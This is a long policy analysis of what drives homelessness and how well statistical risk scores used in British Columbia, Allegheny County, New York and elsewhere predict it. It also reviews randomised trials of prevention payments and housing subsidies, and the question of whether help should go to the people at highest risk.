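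The number of homeless people also depends on how long they stay homeless. First entries per head fell by about 28% between 2018 and 2022, yet the province had more homeless people at the end of that period, partly because spells of homelessness were getting longer. High rents could lengthen spells by making it harder to leave a shelter, and a model of first entries would not detect this. The simpler comparison does include people who stay homeless, but it supports the rent explanation no better.

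Beauregard and colleagues look for an individual factor that could have driven the rise in homelessness. It would have to predict homelessness, be common and have been increasing. Alleged crime predicts entry into homelessness but is rare, and crime rates have not risen since the mid-2010s. Poverty is common, but it has declined. Substance use meets all three conditions. Of the people who were homeless between 2018 and 2023, 68% had a diagnosed substance use disorder, compared with 6% of housed people, and the disorder became more common as fentanyl spread. The researchers call substance use a plausible candidate but say that explaining the trend is beyond the scope of their paper.

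This is the best support in the recent literature for the view that addiction can raise total homelessness, but it rests on an easier test than the one the rent explanation failed. That test was whether homelessness rose fastest in the cities where rents rose fastest. The test for addiction was only whether substance use and homelessness rose at the same time across the province, and rents rose then too. A stronger test would be whether homelessness grew fastest in the cities where addiction grew fastest. Even that would need careful interpretation, because losing a home can lead to drug use, and because addiction may affect only who becomes homeless when housing is short, not how many people do.

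### Asylum seekers and the American count

The number of people in American shelters rose by 43%, or about 149,000, between January 2022 and January 2024. Many news reports blamed housing costs. Meyer, Wyse and Williams (2025), in *Asylum Seekers and the Rise in Homelessness*, traced most of the increase to newly arrived migrants, using shelter records and official estimates from the four places where it was largest:

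| Place | Rise in people in shelters, 2022–2024 | Asylum seekers in shelters, 2024 | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 77,352 | 66,700 | 86% |
| Chicago | 14,590 | 13,679 | 94% |
| Massachusetts | 13,353 | 7,821 | 59% |
| Denver area | 6,556 | 4,300 | 66% |
| United States | about 149,000 | 92,500 (these four places only) | 62% |

They checked this with a second method. Most of the new arrivals were Hispanic, and the Hispanic share of shelter residents had been stable from 2016 to 2022, so they assumed it would have stayed the same without the new arrivals. For example, if a quarter of a city's shelter residents were Hispanic in 2022, and its shelters had 3,000 non-Hispanic residents in 2024, they would expect 1,000 Hispanic residents. If there were 4,000, they would attribute the extra 3,000 to asylum seekers. Most asylum seekers in Massachusetts shelters were Haitian,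 so Meyer and colleagues kept the state's own estimate there. The result for the whole country was 59%.

The total of about 60% is credible because the two methods use different data and agree closely. Chicago's two estimates differ by only 50 people, though New York's are 66,700 and 51,099. Both methods assume that asylum seekers did not take shelter places from other people. If they did, more of the rise would have happened without them. About 40% of the rise remains unexplained, and migration seems to have had little to do with the 17% increase in people sleeping outdoors.

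Local policy had as much to do with the 2024 homelessness count as the number of arrivals did. Almost three million people entered at the southern border with permission to stay while they sought asylum, but only a small fraction were in shelters on the night of the count. New York City and Denver more than doubled their shelter capacity, and Chicago's grew fourfold. Washington, D.C., housed more than 1,000 asylum seekers but left them out of its figures. Florida had a huge increase in asylum applications, but its homelessness rose only 20% and its shelter capacity shrank.

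The count then fell 3.4%, to 745,652 homeless people in January 2025, the first drop since 2016, according to Gonzalez Rice and Calabro (2026) of NLIHC. Smart Cities Dive reports that New York and Illinois had the largest decreases after the largest increases a year earlier. HUD presented the figures as evidence against Housing First. But Meyer and colleagues had expected shelter numbers to fall once cities limited how long migrants could stay and federal policy reduced arrivals, and warned that such a fall might not mean less need. A one-year change of this kind is poor evidence about either rents or Housing First.

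### Why supportive housing barely changes the count

The economist Kevin Corinth (2017) estimated that 100 more supportive housing units reduce a community's homeless count by only about 10, the lower end of O'Flaherty's range of 10 to 20. This is a serious problem for a literal reading of the musical chairs analogy, in which the number of homes decides how many people go without one, so 100 more homes should mean 100 fewer homeless people.

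O'Flaherty's explanation, that most tenants would not have been homeless every night anyway, is only partial. Supportive units are often existing apartments with a subsidy attached. The subsidy gives one person a better chance of getting an apartment without adding to the city's supply, so someone else may miss out. Communities where homelessness is growing may also open more units, which would make the units look less effective than they are. Von Bergmann and Lauster suspect the same problem in Canada, where cities with more subsidised housing do not have clearly less homelessness.

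Boston (2020) observes in *Modeling the Relationship Between the Housing First Approach and Homelessness* that researchers know very little about how Housing First affects a community's overall homelessness rate. Corinth's result is a reason to doubt that supportive units alone will empty a city's shelters, but it provides little evidence about whether a large increase in ordinary housing would lower both rents and homelessness.

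### Where the critics' premise holds

Moon and Guha assume that individual traits are not the main determinants of homelessness. The evidence supports them on differences between American cities. Higher rents go with more homelessness in comparisons of places, in studies that follow the same places over time, and in estimates based on land-use rules, and each approach has different weaknesses. The evidence against illness and addiction as explanations is less secure because they are so poorly measured. Poverty also appears to matter after accounting for rent.

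The premise that housing costs determine homelessness is much less secure as an explanation of why homelessness has grown. The number of people on British Columbia's benefit rolls with no fixed address for three months rose tenfold between 2000 and 2024. Even with an elasticity of 2.1, rents would have had to triple after inflation to produce that increase, and with GAO's estimate they would have had to rise about thirteenfold. Changes in recording may have exaggerated the increase, since street counts rose far less. Still, rent alone is unlikely to explain growth this large. Addiction is a plausible cause, but nobody has yet tested it properly.

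## How accurately the scores find people who will become homeless

The model builders' case depends on finding the people who will become homeless. The best recent evidence that they can comes from Beauregard and colleagues, who used 45 risk factors to predict who in British Columbia would become homeless for the first time. This is the same study in which rising local rents did not predict homelessness.

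### The British Columbia model

The researchers counted people as homeless if a benefits office listed them with no fixed address for three months in a row, they stayed in a shelter, or a hospital recorded them as homeless during an admission. This definition includes some couch surfers, whom most American models miss. The main model covers people born in 1986 or later who grew up in the province and stayed there, because only their records go back to childhood.

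The model starts with the monthly risk of becoming homeless for someone of a given age with none of the risk factors. It then multiplies that risk by a number, called a hazard ratio, for each factor the person has:

monthly risk = baseline risk at that age × hazard ratio 1 × hazard ratio 2 × …

A hazard ratio of 2 means that people with a factor have twice the monthly risk of people without it who are alike in every other recorded respect.

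| Risk factor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Substance use disorder, diagnosed at least four months ago | 4.56 |
| Alleged crime in the past three months | 3.98 |
| Substance use disorder, diagnosed in the past three months | 3.43 |
| On income assistance for at least four months | 3.30 |
| Did not finish high school | 2.61 |
| Single without children | 2.60 |
| Emergency room visit in the past three months | 2.13 |
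| Foster care between ages 12 and 17 | 1.32 |
| Male | 1.11 |

The monthly risk for a man who never finished high school, has been on income assistance for a year and has a long-standing substance use disorder is about 44 times that of an otherwise similar woman with none of these factors (1.11 × 3.30 × 2.61 × 4.56). A recent alleged crime would raise the figure to more than 170.

Two-thirds of homeless people in the province are men, but being male raises the risk by only 11% once the model accounts for the other predictors. Sex probably stands in for other facts, such as criminal charges and living alone, so a model with records this detailed could drop it and lose little accuracy.

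These hazard ratios are not causal effects, and the figure for income assistance may be too high because of how the province counts homelessness. Benefits offices can list only their own clients as having no fixed address, and 43% of the people counted as homeless appear only in those offices' records. Someone who sleeps on friends' sofas and never claims benefits may not enter the data.

To test the model, Beauregard and colleagues refitted it on data up to the end of 2022. They ranked everyone by predicted risk in each month of 2023 and checked who became homeless over the following 12 months. Of the 0.025% with the highest predicted risk, 24.6% became homeless, which is 79 times the average rate. The top 1% accounted for 32% of all first entries into homelessness, the top 3% for more than half, and the top 10% for 80%.

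These are strong results for such a rare event, but the figure for the highest-risk group is uncertain. It comes from 2,178 monthly observations, or about 180 people in an average month, and the same person can appear in several months. The model also overstated the risk in this group, although it ranked people correctly. Shelter records begin in 2018, so someone whose only earlier homelessness was in shelters before then would count as a first-time case. People with a history of homelessness are easier to predict, so this may make the model look more accurate than it is. When the researchers included adults of all ages who had lived in the province recently, wherever they grew up, the rate in the highest-risk group fell to just under 20%.

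A model with only five predictors matched the full model in the highest-risk group and did slightly worse just below it. The predictors were a long-standing substance use disorder, recent treatment for substance use, a recent alleged crime, a recent release from custody, and a continuing spell on income assistance. Dropping all the childhood records from the full model made almost no difference, because people with troubled childhoods tend to have the adult problems that the model already includes. The group ranked highest using childhood records alone still had a 6% chance of becoming homeless within a year, 20 times the average.

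This weakens both the argument that the models rely on the wrong predictors and the case for collecting hundreds of inputs about each person, as Allegheny County does. Facts about individuals do predict homelessness, and a handful of them provide most of the models' accuracy.

### False alarms and misses

The 79-fold figure describes a very small group. In a population of one million with the same average risk, about 3,100 people would become homeless for the first time within a year. The table estimates what would happen if an agency contacted different numbers of people in this population, assuming that the shares of first entries reported in the study hold over a full year.

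| Group contacted | People contacted | Become homeless | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.025% | 250 | 62 | 188 | 3,040 |
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 990 | 9,010 | 2,110 |
| Top 3% | 30,000 | 1,550 | 28,450 | 1,550 |
| Top 10% | 100,000 | 2,480 | 97,520 | 620 |

The model's impressive precision of about 25% applies to a list that contains only 2% of the people who become homeless. An agency that wants to reach half of them has to accept a precision of about 5%. That might be reasonable for deciding whom to call or send a letter, but not for deciding who gets several thousand dollars in rent.

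Scores based on records like these will inevitably miss some people. Beauregard and colleagues looked for 20 kinds of adverse event in the year before people first became homeless, including emergency room visits, new diagnoses, alleged crimes and new benefit claims. About a quarter of the people had none.

Some apparent false alarms are people who become homeless later. Vajiac and colleagues, who predicted homelessness among Allegheny County tenants facing eviction, followed up the 100 people their model had ranked highest in May 2019. Within a year, 25 had used homelessness services. Of the other 75, who looked like false alarms at that point, seven used the services within four years, bringing the total to 32.

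Even among families who ask for help, most do not enter a shelter. A literature review by LEO, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame, cites a Chicago study in which 2% of families who sought financial help and were not offered it entered a shelter. In New York City, where the right to shelter makes shelter use more common, fewer than 15% of families who applied for prevention services entered one within two to three years.

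### Why some researchers call prediction exceptionally difficult

Meyer, Wyse and others (2024) linked American census and survey data to records of taxes, food benefits, housing assistance and public health insurance. According to Beauregard and colleagues, Meyer's team concluded that predicting who will become homeless is exceptionally difficult, because the finances of people who become homeless look so much like those of poor people who stay housed.

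Beauregard and colleagues give three reasons for their better results. They observe people entering homelessness, whereas the American data show who is homeless at a single point in time. Their records are monthly, so they can see a crisis develop, and the records cover health and criminal justice as well as money.

Their data support this explanation. In Ontario, where they had tax records, average earnings among people who later became homeless fell from $9,400 six years beforehand to $4,800 in the year before. The decline was serious but slow, and many poor people who keep their homes earn that little. In British Columbia, the share of future homeless people receiving benefits also rose slowly, from 35% four years before they became homeless to 46% in the month before.

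Other events rose much faster. The share of people with an alleged crime in a given month went from 1.6% four years before they became homeless to 4% in the last month, when they were 51 times as likely to have one as other people. The share visiting an emergency room went from about 5% to 12%. These events are better indicators of when someone will become homeless than a low income is. Their link to homelessness is much weaker once the model accounts for the other factors, so the 51-fold difference for alleged crime shrinks to a hazard ratio of 3.98.

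The disagreement is therefore partly about data and partly about what counts as success. A researcher with only annual income records would predict homelessness poorly. A researcher with British Columbia's records can find a small group at very high risk, but three-quarters of that group do not become homeless within the year. Beauregard and colleagues do not describe a test of their model with economic records alone, which would show how much the health and justice data improve its predictions.

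### The wrong outcome in Allegheny County

Rich records do not help if a model predicts the wrong thing. Until its update, the Allegheny Housing Assessment predicted three harms but not homelessness. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services tested how well that version and the new one, which adds a homelessness model, rank people for each outcome:

| Outcome within 12 months | AUC before the update | AUC after the update |
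|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Psychiatric admission | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A tool that for years helped decide who got housing had an AUC of 0.54, which means it was barely better than chance at identifying who would otherwise be homeless.

Decisions are made at the top of the list. Of the people who scored 8 to 10 under the old version, 41% became homeless, compared with about 32% of everyone assessed. Under the new version, 56% did. The county also ran both versions on people assessed between March and May 2025. Within two weeks, 19.0% of those with the top score under the new version had used a shelter or met an outreach worker, compared with 15.2% under the old version and 8.3% of everyone assessed.

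The new version is still about as good as the old one at finding people who will go to jail or use emergency rooms often, and the people it ranks highest die at almost the same rate (4.4% in its top three scores, compared with 4.5% in the old version's).

Health and jail records predict homelessness well in British Columbia, while a score built to predict hospital and jail use did badly in Allegheny County (Pittsburgh), probably mainly because the two places rank different groups. Substance use disorders are far more common among homeless people in British Columbia than among housed people, so the diagnosis separates the two groups well. Allegheny County ranks only people who have already asked for housing, and 82% of them report a disability. Illness is so common in this group that it is a much weaker predictor of who will still be homeless next year. Past use of housing services, on which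 the new homelessness model draws heavily, is a better predictor.

Whether the old score predicted the wrong outcomes depends on what the county wanted. If it meant to house the people most likely to come to harm, the old score identified them reasonably well, and its builders had reasons to distrust the homelessness records. But the county now justifies the change with evidence that its housing programmes prevent future homelessness. On that reasoning, the old score left out the outcome that housing was most likely to change. An AUC of 0.73 for jail could not have revealed this, because an AUC measures only how well a model predicts the outcome its builders chose.

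### Whether housing data improve the predictions

If rents and landlords matter as much as the critics say, adding data about them might help the scores find people whom health and justice records miss. The most direct evidence comes from New York City, whose model combines individual, building and neighbourhood data. The model picked out 6,275 people as the most likely to apply for family shelter in 2014, and 4,161 of them (66%) did, compared with about 1% of everyone in the data. Those 4,161 people were only a tenth of all the adults who applied. To find half of those adults, the city would have had to contact 94,625 people, of whom 22% went on to apply.

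The 66% probably overstates how well the model would work for prevention. Two of its ten strongest predictors were codes for living in a hotel or motel and for living in domestic violence housing, so some of these families had arguably lost their homes already. When the researchers left out families who were in a shelter or applying for one, 35% of the group at highest risk applied within two years. The groups are different sizes, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 35% is still higher than the researchers' estimate for families already receiving prevention help, which was a rate of nearly 20% if they had not received it. Collinson, Schretzman and colleagues (*Predicting Family Homelessness Using Machine Learning*, 2016) calculated that targeting by the model could avert almost 1,000 shelter entries over two years. Their simulation uses the effect of help measured in earlier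 studies of the programme, and families whom the city approaches unasked may respond differently.

According to the city's brief, the full model was 30% more accurate at predicting which buildings families will leave for shelters than models that used only eviction locations and the addresses of past shelter applicants, the information already guiding the city's outreach. The brief gives no figure for how much the building and neighbourhood data improved predictions for individuals.

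This supports adding housing data, but earlier shelter applications from the same building or block, which were among the strongest predictors, reflect the building's past tenants as much as its rents or its owner. Code violations and repair orders are closer to what the critics have in mind, but the brief does not report their contribution separately.

The Allegheny eviction model is weaker evidence on this point. Every tenant in the group had a recent eviction case, so the most obvious warning sign could not help rank them.

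The model still beat the best simple rule, ranking tenants by how recently they had been homeless, by at least 20%. An approximation of the county's first-come, first-served queue did far worse, with only three of every 100 tenants it selected going on to use homelessness services. Vajiac and colleagues also ran the model live from September 2022, without acting on its list. Of the 100 tenants on that list, 22 used homelessness services over the next year, and 17 of those 22 had neither asked for rental assistance nor received it. The best argument for the model is that it can find people who never join the queue, though the simple rule would have found many of the same people. Among those who became homeless without asking for help, the model identified 28% and the rule 23%.

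Data about places could help more when a programme covers many places. *Homelessness prediction models in high-income countries* (Stängl, Baniunaite and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Tsai and colleagues published in 2024 for soldiers leaving the US Army. The first uses mainly county data, such as the unemployment rate and the share of children who lack enough food, plus a few facts about the soldier, such as rank and type of discharge. The second takes the soldiers whom the first model flags and uses their records and their answers to ten questions about themselves. Soldiers go home to counties all over the country, so county conditions vary among them, unlike among applicants in Pittsburgh. But a two-stage design does not show whether the county data would improve a model that already had the personal data.

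Utility bills are another source of information about both a home and its occupant. *The value of utility payment history in predicting first-time homelessness* (Middleton, Boynton and colleagues, 2023) used the billing records of 86,317 account holders in Spokane County, Washington, 299 of whom later became homeless. The strongest of the five inputs in its general model was the number of different people who had held an account at the address, a rough measure of tenant turnover. The next strongest were the amount owed and the number of overdue bills.

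The model had an AUC of 0.857. At the cutoff the researchers used, it caught 86% of the cases but flagged 35% of all monthly records, and only about 0.2% of the flagged records belonged to someone who became homeless within a year. When an outcome is this rare, even a model that ranks risk well produces a very large number of false alarms. Middleton and colleagues suggest using the model only as a low-cost first screen. The model also misses people whose name is not on a bill, including many who share a home informally just before they enter a shelter.

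Middleton and colleagues compare their results with those of a Massachusetts model that used health and criminal justice records. That model had an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 11.7%, and it found 78% of cases. Health and justice data appear to predict homelessness much better, but the two models covered different people in different states and used different cutoffs.

A fair test of housing data would score the same people with personal records alone, with housing data alone, and with both. The New York research came closest. Middleton and colleagues expect that combining utility bills with health or justice records would improve predictions, but they lacked the data to try it. Vajiac and colleagues lacked the information on owners and buildings that improved eviction forecasts in St. Louis. Beauregard and colleagues had the richest personal records, but their only housing information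 was the median rent and income level of the neighbourhood. It is therefore too early to say that housing data add little accuracy, and the New York results suggest that they add some.

### Earlier models and what followed

Many of these models derive from one built for New York City's prevention programme. In *Efficient Targeting of Homelessness Prevention Services for Families*, Shinn, Greer and colleagues (2013) followed 11,105 families who had applied for help between 2004 and 2008, of whom 12.8% entered a shelter within three years. The researchers compared caseworkers' decisions with those that would have followed from a statistical model, which used the same kind of regression as the British Columbia study. They also shortened the model to 15 questions that staff could score by hand.

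Both versions did better than the caseworkers. Vanderbilt University (2013), where Shinn worked, reported that the model would have increased correct targeting of families who entered shelters by 26% and reduced misses by almost two-thirds. The predictors included recent moves, past evictions, earlier shelter applications, contact with protective services and not having a high school diploma. The city adopted the model, and Stängl and colleagues report that Mullen and others tested and updated it in 2022 with data on 48,450 families.

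In Los Angeles, the California Policy Lab's *Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles* (2019) used records from several county agencies to predict homelessness among single adults who were using county services. Vajiac and colleagues put the precision of these predictions at 29%, but they suspect the data miss many people who became homeless, because in a warm climate people can sleep outdoors without using a shelter. If so, some of the apparent false alarms were correct predictions. The work led to the county's Homelessness Prevention Unit. The California Policy Lab's *Preventing Homelessness* (2021) evaluated the questionnaires that prevention staff were using to assess people who came forward themselves.

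The precision of these models varies enormously, mostly because they rank different groups and flag different shares of them:

| Model | People ranked | Base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, top 0.025% | Residents never homeless before | 0.3% | 25% | 2% |
| British Columbia, top 1% | The same | 0.3% | About 10% | 32% |
| New York families, top 6,275 | Low-income families | 1% | 66% | 10% |
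| Allegheny evictions, top 100 | Tenants facing eviction | 2% | 20% | 22% |
| Allegheny Housing Assessment, top score | People seeking housing | 32% | 58% | 16% |
| Spokane utility bills | Account holders | 0.06% | 0.2% | 86% |

The Allegheny Housing Assessment's precision of 58% is more than twice that of the British Columbia model. But the Allegheny tool is only 1.8 times as precise as picking people at random, while the British Columbia model is 79 times as precise. Quoting the 58% without the base rate would make the Allegheny tool look far more powerful than it is.

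Few of these results have been tested outside the place that produced them. Stängl and colleagues found 25 models in 15 studies, 13 of them American, in a search that ended in 2024. Only two of the models had been externally validated, meaning tested on data not used to build them. Both were versions of New York's family model, one long and one short, and they were also tested in New York. Only two of the studies reported calibration, which is whether about 20% of people given a 20% risk become homeless.

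Calibration matters when an agency uses the predicted risk itself and not just the ranking, for example by offering help to anyone above a 20% risk. The British Columbia model ranked people correctly but overestimated the highest risks, so an agency using such a threshold would spend money on people whose real risk was below it.

The musical chairs argument implies that individual predictors work less well where housing is scarcest, which is another reason to test models in more than one place. Beauregard and colleagues have data on Vancouver and on small towns in the same province, so they could check whether their model finds a smaller share of new cases in Vancouver. But they report accuracy only for the province as a whole.

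## Whether help does most for the people at highest risk

A risk score estimates a person's chance of becoming homeless without help. The benefit of help is how much it lowers that chance:

benefit = risk without help − risk with help

Suppose a city can give $5,000 grants to 100 people. It could choose people with a 60% risk of homelessness, whose debts are so large that the grant would lower their risk only to 55%. Or it could choose people with a 20% risk, whose whole debt the grant would cover, lowering their risk to 5%. Grants to the first group would prevent 5 cases of homelessness, at $100,000 per case prevented, while grants to the second would prevent 15, at about $33,000 per case. A city that gave grants to the people with the highest risk scores would choose the first group.

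Ranking by risk works well if help removes the same share of everyone's risk. A grant that halved every risk would prevent 30 cases among 100 people at 60% risk and 10 among 100 people at 20%. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, assumed this pattern when they simulated services for Allegheny County's clients, and said service designers typically hope for it. They also simulated a pattern in which help lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, and one in which it helps people at moderate risk most. They had no measured effects, so they could not determine which pattern is right.

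*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that choosing people by risk does better than choosing at random, and that choosing them by how much they would benefit from help usually does better still. But benefit is hard to estimate from real data because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that there can be moral reasons to prioritize by risk, such as a belief that the worst-off deserve help first. An agency with this belief can defend a risk score even where help achieves little, but it cannot also claim that its ranking prevents the most homelessness.

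### Experiments with one-off payments

Small payments prevent some homelessness. Chicago has a call centre for people who need help with rent or a deposit, but money for this help is not always available. Evans, Sullivan and Wallskog (2016), in *The impact of homelessness prevention programs on homelessness*, compared 4,448 callers from 2010 to 2012 according to whether money was available when they called. Callers could not predict this, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. Those who called when money was available were 76% less likely to enter a shelter.

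Phillips and Sullivan (2025), in *Do Homelessness Prevention Programs Prevent Homelessness?*, ran the first randomised trial of financial help on its own, in Santa Clara County, California, where rents are much higher. Applicants answered a prevention version of the VI-SPDAT, scored from 0 to 29. The programme paid everyone who scored above 13 and nobody who scored below 8. From July 2019 to December 2020, a computer lottery decided who was offered help among people who scored 8 to 13 and had no other programme to turn to. The main results cover the 578 people who joined before the pandemic. The offer raised the share who received any help from 12% to 68%.

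| Experiment | Homeless without the offer | Homeless with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, within 6 months | 2.1% | About 0.5% |
| Santa Clara County, within 6 months | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Santa Clara County, within 12 months | 7.2% | 1.9% |

About 96% of the people who lost the lottery had no recorded homelessness six months later, and about 93% had none after a year. Not all of them kept their homes. The county's records miss people who moved in with relatives, left the county or slept outdoors without meeting an outreach worker. Phillips and Sullivan also looked for changes of address and found that 11% of the people they could trace moved within six months. The rate was one percentage point lower for those offered money, but the true difference could be anything from eight points lower to seven points higher. The payments may therefore have prevented shelter stays without stopping many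 people from moving in with relatives.

The six-month result is based on about 15 people who were homeless in the control group and two in the other group. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. After adjusting for when and where people applied, the researchers estimate that the help reduced homelessness by 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 6.5 points.

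Most of the money went to people who would have stayed housed without it, which makes each prevented case expensive. Evans and colleagues estimated that preventing one case in Chicago cost $10,300 and produced more than $20,000 in benefits. In Santa Clara County, the offer cost an extra $1,898 in payments per person, and Phillips and Sullivan estimated $2.47 in benefits for each dollar of net public cost. But more than half of those benefits come from a predicted fall in violent crime, which they extrapolated from earlier research, and most of the rest is the value of the cash to recipients. Excluding both, the costs exceed the benefits.

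California is nevertheless basing a statewide prevention strategy on the county's programme, according to Mountain View Voice's *State homeless prevention plan modeled on Santa Clara County* (2026).

Among people who applied from March to December 2020, only 1.2% of the control group became homeless, and the payments had no detectable effect. Phillips and Sullivan attribute the low rate to eviction bans and emergency rent aid, which left little homelessness for the payments to prevent. Critics of risk scores can fairly cite this as a case where policies for everyone did more than targeting individuals, although shelters and other services also changed during the pandemic.

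### Who gained most from the payments

In Chicago, the callers with the lowest incomes benefited most. In Santa Clara County, the effect was larger for people who had been homeless before and for households without children. People with above-average scores benefited slightly more than people with lower scores, but chance could explain the difference. The same was true when the researchers divided people by a risk estimate based on all their data.

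This evidence mildly supports ranking by risk, within a narrow range. The lottery left out the highest scorers, and even their predicted risk was only 3.9%, compared with 2.2% for people in the lottery's range. Help can lower risks this small by only a few points, so people at higher risk have more to gain almost by definition. These trials included nobody like the person at 60% risk whom a grant barely helps.

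The trials also cannot rule out that recipients kept homes that other people would have found, as the musical chairs analogy implies. Phillips and Sullivan cite earlier studies in which prevention programmes had similar effects on individuals and on whole communities, which suggests little displacement, but they leave the question open.

### The Los Angeles trial

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit offers a better test, because the people it contacts have about a one in four risk of becoming homeless. The California Policy Lab, which built the unit's risk model, has been running a randomised trial of the programme since February 2023 and expects results in 2027.

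Staff contact people drawn at random from the model's high-risk list, and the control group is not contacted. The main outcome is any sign of homelessness in benefit, health or homelessness-service records. The trial also randomises the size of the grant to test whether a larger one makes a difference. County News reported that a single person could get $4,000 or $6,000. Including staff, the programme costs a little over $12,000 per household.

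The only outcome figures so far come from the pilot that preceded the trial. Between May 2022 and February 2023, the unit tried to reach 1,620 people and enrolled 335. The California Policy Lab compared the two groups over 18 months, adjusting for differences in their records:

| Outcome within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% |
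| Interim housing or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Jail booking by the sheriff | 8.1% | 13.9% |

The trial's most prominent finding is a 71% fall in the use of interim housing and outreach, but that figure is based on about six enrolled people who used them. On the trial's main outcome, a broader measure of homelessness, chance could explain the difference.

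People were not randomly assigned to the programme, and those who enrolled already had fewer arrests and mental health crises than the others. Staff may also have failed to reach some of those who did not enrol because they had already lost their phones or homes. The California Policy Lab's director told LAist that 90% of participants finish the programme still housed, but it lasts four to six months, and more than a quarter of the pilot's participants had some record of homelessness within 18 months.

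Low enrolment could also make the trial's result hard to interpret. Suppose the programme lowers a participant's risk of homelessness from 30% to 20%, but only one in five of the people contacted enrols. The rate of homelessness in the whole contacted group would then be 28%, compared with 30% in the control group. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, or about 3,000 if one in three enrols. The unit has since raised its enrolment rate by 67%, but a disappointing result in 2027 could still mean that too few people enrolled, rather than that the help was ineffective.

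Because the trial covers only people on the high-risk list, it can show whether help works for them, but not whether the same money would prevent more homelessness among people at moderate risk.

### Long shelter stays in Allegheny County

The same question applies to supportive housing, which costs much more per person. In the April 2026 policy brief *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, Díaz, Martínez and colleagues argue that the county often houses people who would soon have left the shelter anyway. The median shelter stay is about two weeks, while arranging housing can take months. A fifth of shelter users account for 64% of shelter nights.

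One model uses health, court, employment and housing records to predict, on the day someone enters a shelter, whether they will be homeless for a long time.

| Shelter entrants flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 41.1% | 3.3% |
| Top 5% | 36.6% | 14.7% |
| Top 10% | 31.3% | 25.1% |
| Everyone | 12.5% | 100% |

The federal definition of chronic homelessness was hardly better than no screening at identifying future long stays. It also creates the incentive to stay homeless that Eide warns about, since someone who moves to a friend's couch may lose their place in line. A forecast made on arrival would weaken that incentive.

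According to the brief, housing the people the model flags would prevent 2.4 times as many extended stays per unit as current practice. On its website, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services instead says it would prevent 2.4 times as many shelter days as housing the average shelter resident. Current practice is a different baseline, because the county already ranks applicants by a score. The website's version fits the table better. Long stays are 2.5 times as common in the top 10% as among all entrants (31.3% against 12.5%), so one would expect a ratio near 2.4 if housing worked equally well for everyone.

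The brief states the study's main assumption: "Housing works. The question is who gets it." The county's January report on its housing score also cites evidence that housing programmes "effectively eliminate" the risk of future homelessness. If they do, a person's risk with housing is zero, so the benefit of housing equals their risk without it, and a risk score would also measure benefit.

The brief's evidence is a chart in which shelter use drops sharply when people move into subsidised housing. But shelter use would have dropped for many of them anyway, since most people leave shelters within weeks. Randomised trials are better evidence, and they show large effects. Ortuzar, Phillips and Sullivan tested temporary rent subsidies in Santa Clara County and found that, while the subsidy lasted, the offer cut the share of people who were homeless by a third and shelter days by two-thirds. The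 effects can also outlast the help. A Los Angeles study of short-term rental help found less homelessness over four years of follow-up, according to the California Policy Lab's *New Study Finds Rapid Re-Housing Reduces Homelessness Long After Rental Assistance Ends* (2026).

Only about half of the people offered a subsidy in the Santa Clara trial managed to lease a home. So even if housing ends homelessness for nearly everyone who moves in, many people who get an offer may not benefit. If the people at highest risk find it hardest to move in, the advantage of choosing them shrinks. Suppose half of the people in the model's top 10% would move in, compared with 80% of average residents. Every 100 offers would then prevent about 16 long stays in the top group and 10 among average residents, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 2.5. This matters less for supportive housing, where the agency often has a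 unit ready, than for subsidies that tenants must take to a private landlord.

Díaz and colleagues also use poor targeting to explain Corinth's estimate that 100 extra subsidised units reduce the homeless count by only about 10. Even if better targeting multiplied that reduction by 2.4, the count would fall by about 24, still far less than the number of units added.

### Estimating risk after the agency has started using scores

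A county that already houses people by score can underestimate their risk when it updates its model. Suppose it housed 150 of the 200 people with the top score. Six of those 150 later became homeless, as did 20 of the 50 it didn't house. A model trained on all 200 would put their risk at 13%. The county might then rank them below people who have a 25% risk and have never had help, and stop housing the top-scoring group, even though 40% of its members became homeless when they weren't housed.

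Allegheny County's remedy, training only on people who did not get housing, gives the correct-looking rate of 40% in this example. Its analysts also weight these people, because too few of them are high scorers. The usual formula is

weight = 1 ÷ (1 − chance of getting housing)

Each of the 50 had a 75% chance of housing, so with these weights they represent all 200. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimates each person's chance of housing from their earlier scores, whether they were chronically homeless, whether they belonged to a priority group, and which caseworker they had.

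The method fails if people missed out for reasons that the records do not contain. Suppose 15 of the 50 dropped off the waiting list because a relative took them in, and none of the 15 became homeless. The rate among the other 35 was then 57%, which is probably a better guide to what would have happened to the 150 people the county housed if they had not been helped. The error can also go the other way, if staff passed over people who were in jail or could not be found.

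Weights also become unreliable when the county houses nearly everyone of a certain kind. If such people have a 98% chance of being housed, each one who isn't housed counts 50 times, so a few unusual cases can determine the estimate. If the county houses all of them, there is no one left to show how they would fare without housing. The same gap can occur for any service. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023), a study of housing in Los Angeles, did not estimate how people without disabilities would fare in supportive housing, which is meant for people with disabilities.

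Assigning some places at random would solve much of this problem. Wilder and Welle propose a way to evaluate a service while still giving most places to people at high risk, and *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes randomising within the priority queue for housing. If people with the same score have a known chance of getting a unit, a county can estimate the unit's effect by comparing those who got one with those who did not. Both designs were tested on real county records with simulated effects, so the results show how a county could measure the benefit of housing, but not how large that benefit is.

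### Predicting how each person would do in each service

A single risk score also cannot help an agency choose between services. Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny County's human services department, told Data-Smart City Solutions that money "isn't the deciding factor" for some people who become homeless. If such a person scored high, an agency that assigns rent assistance by score would give them money they may not need.

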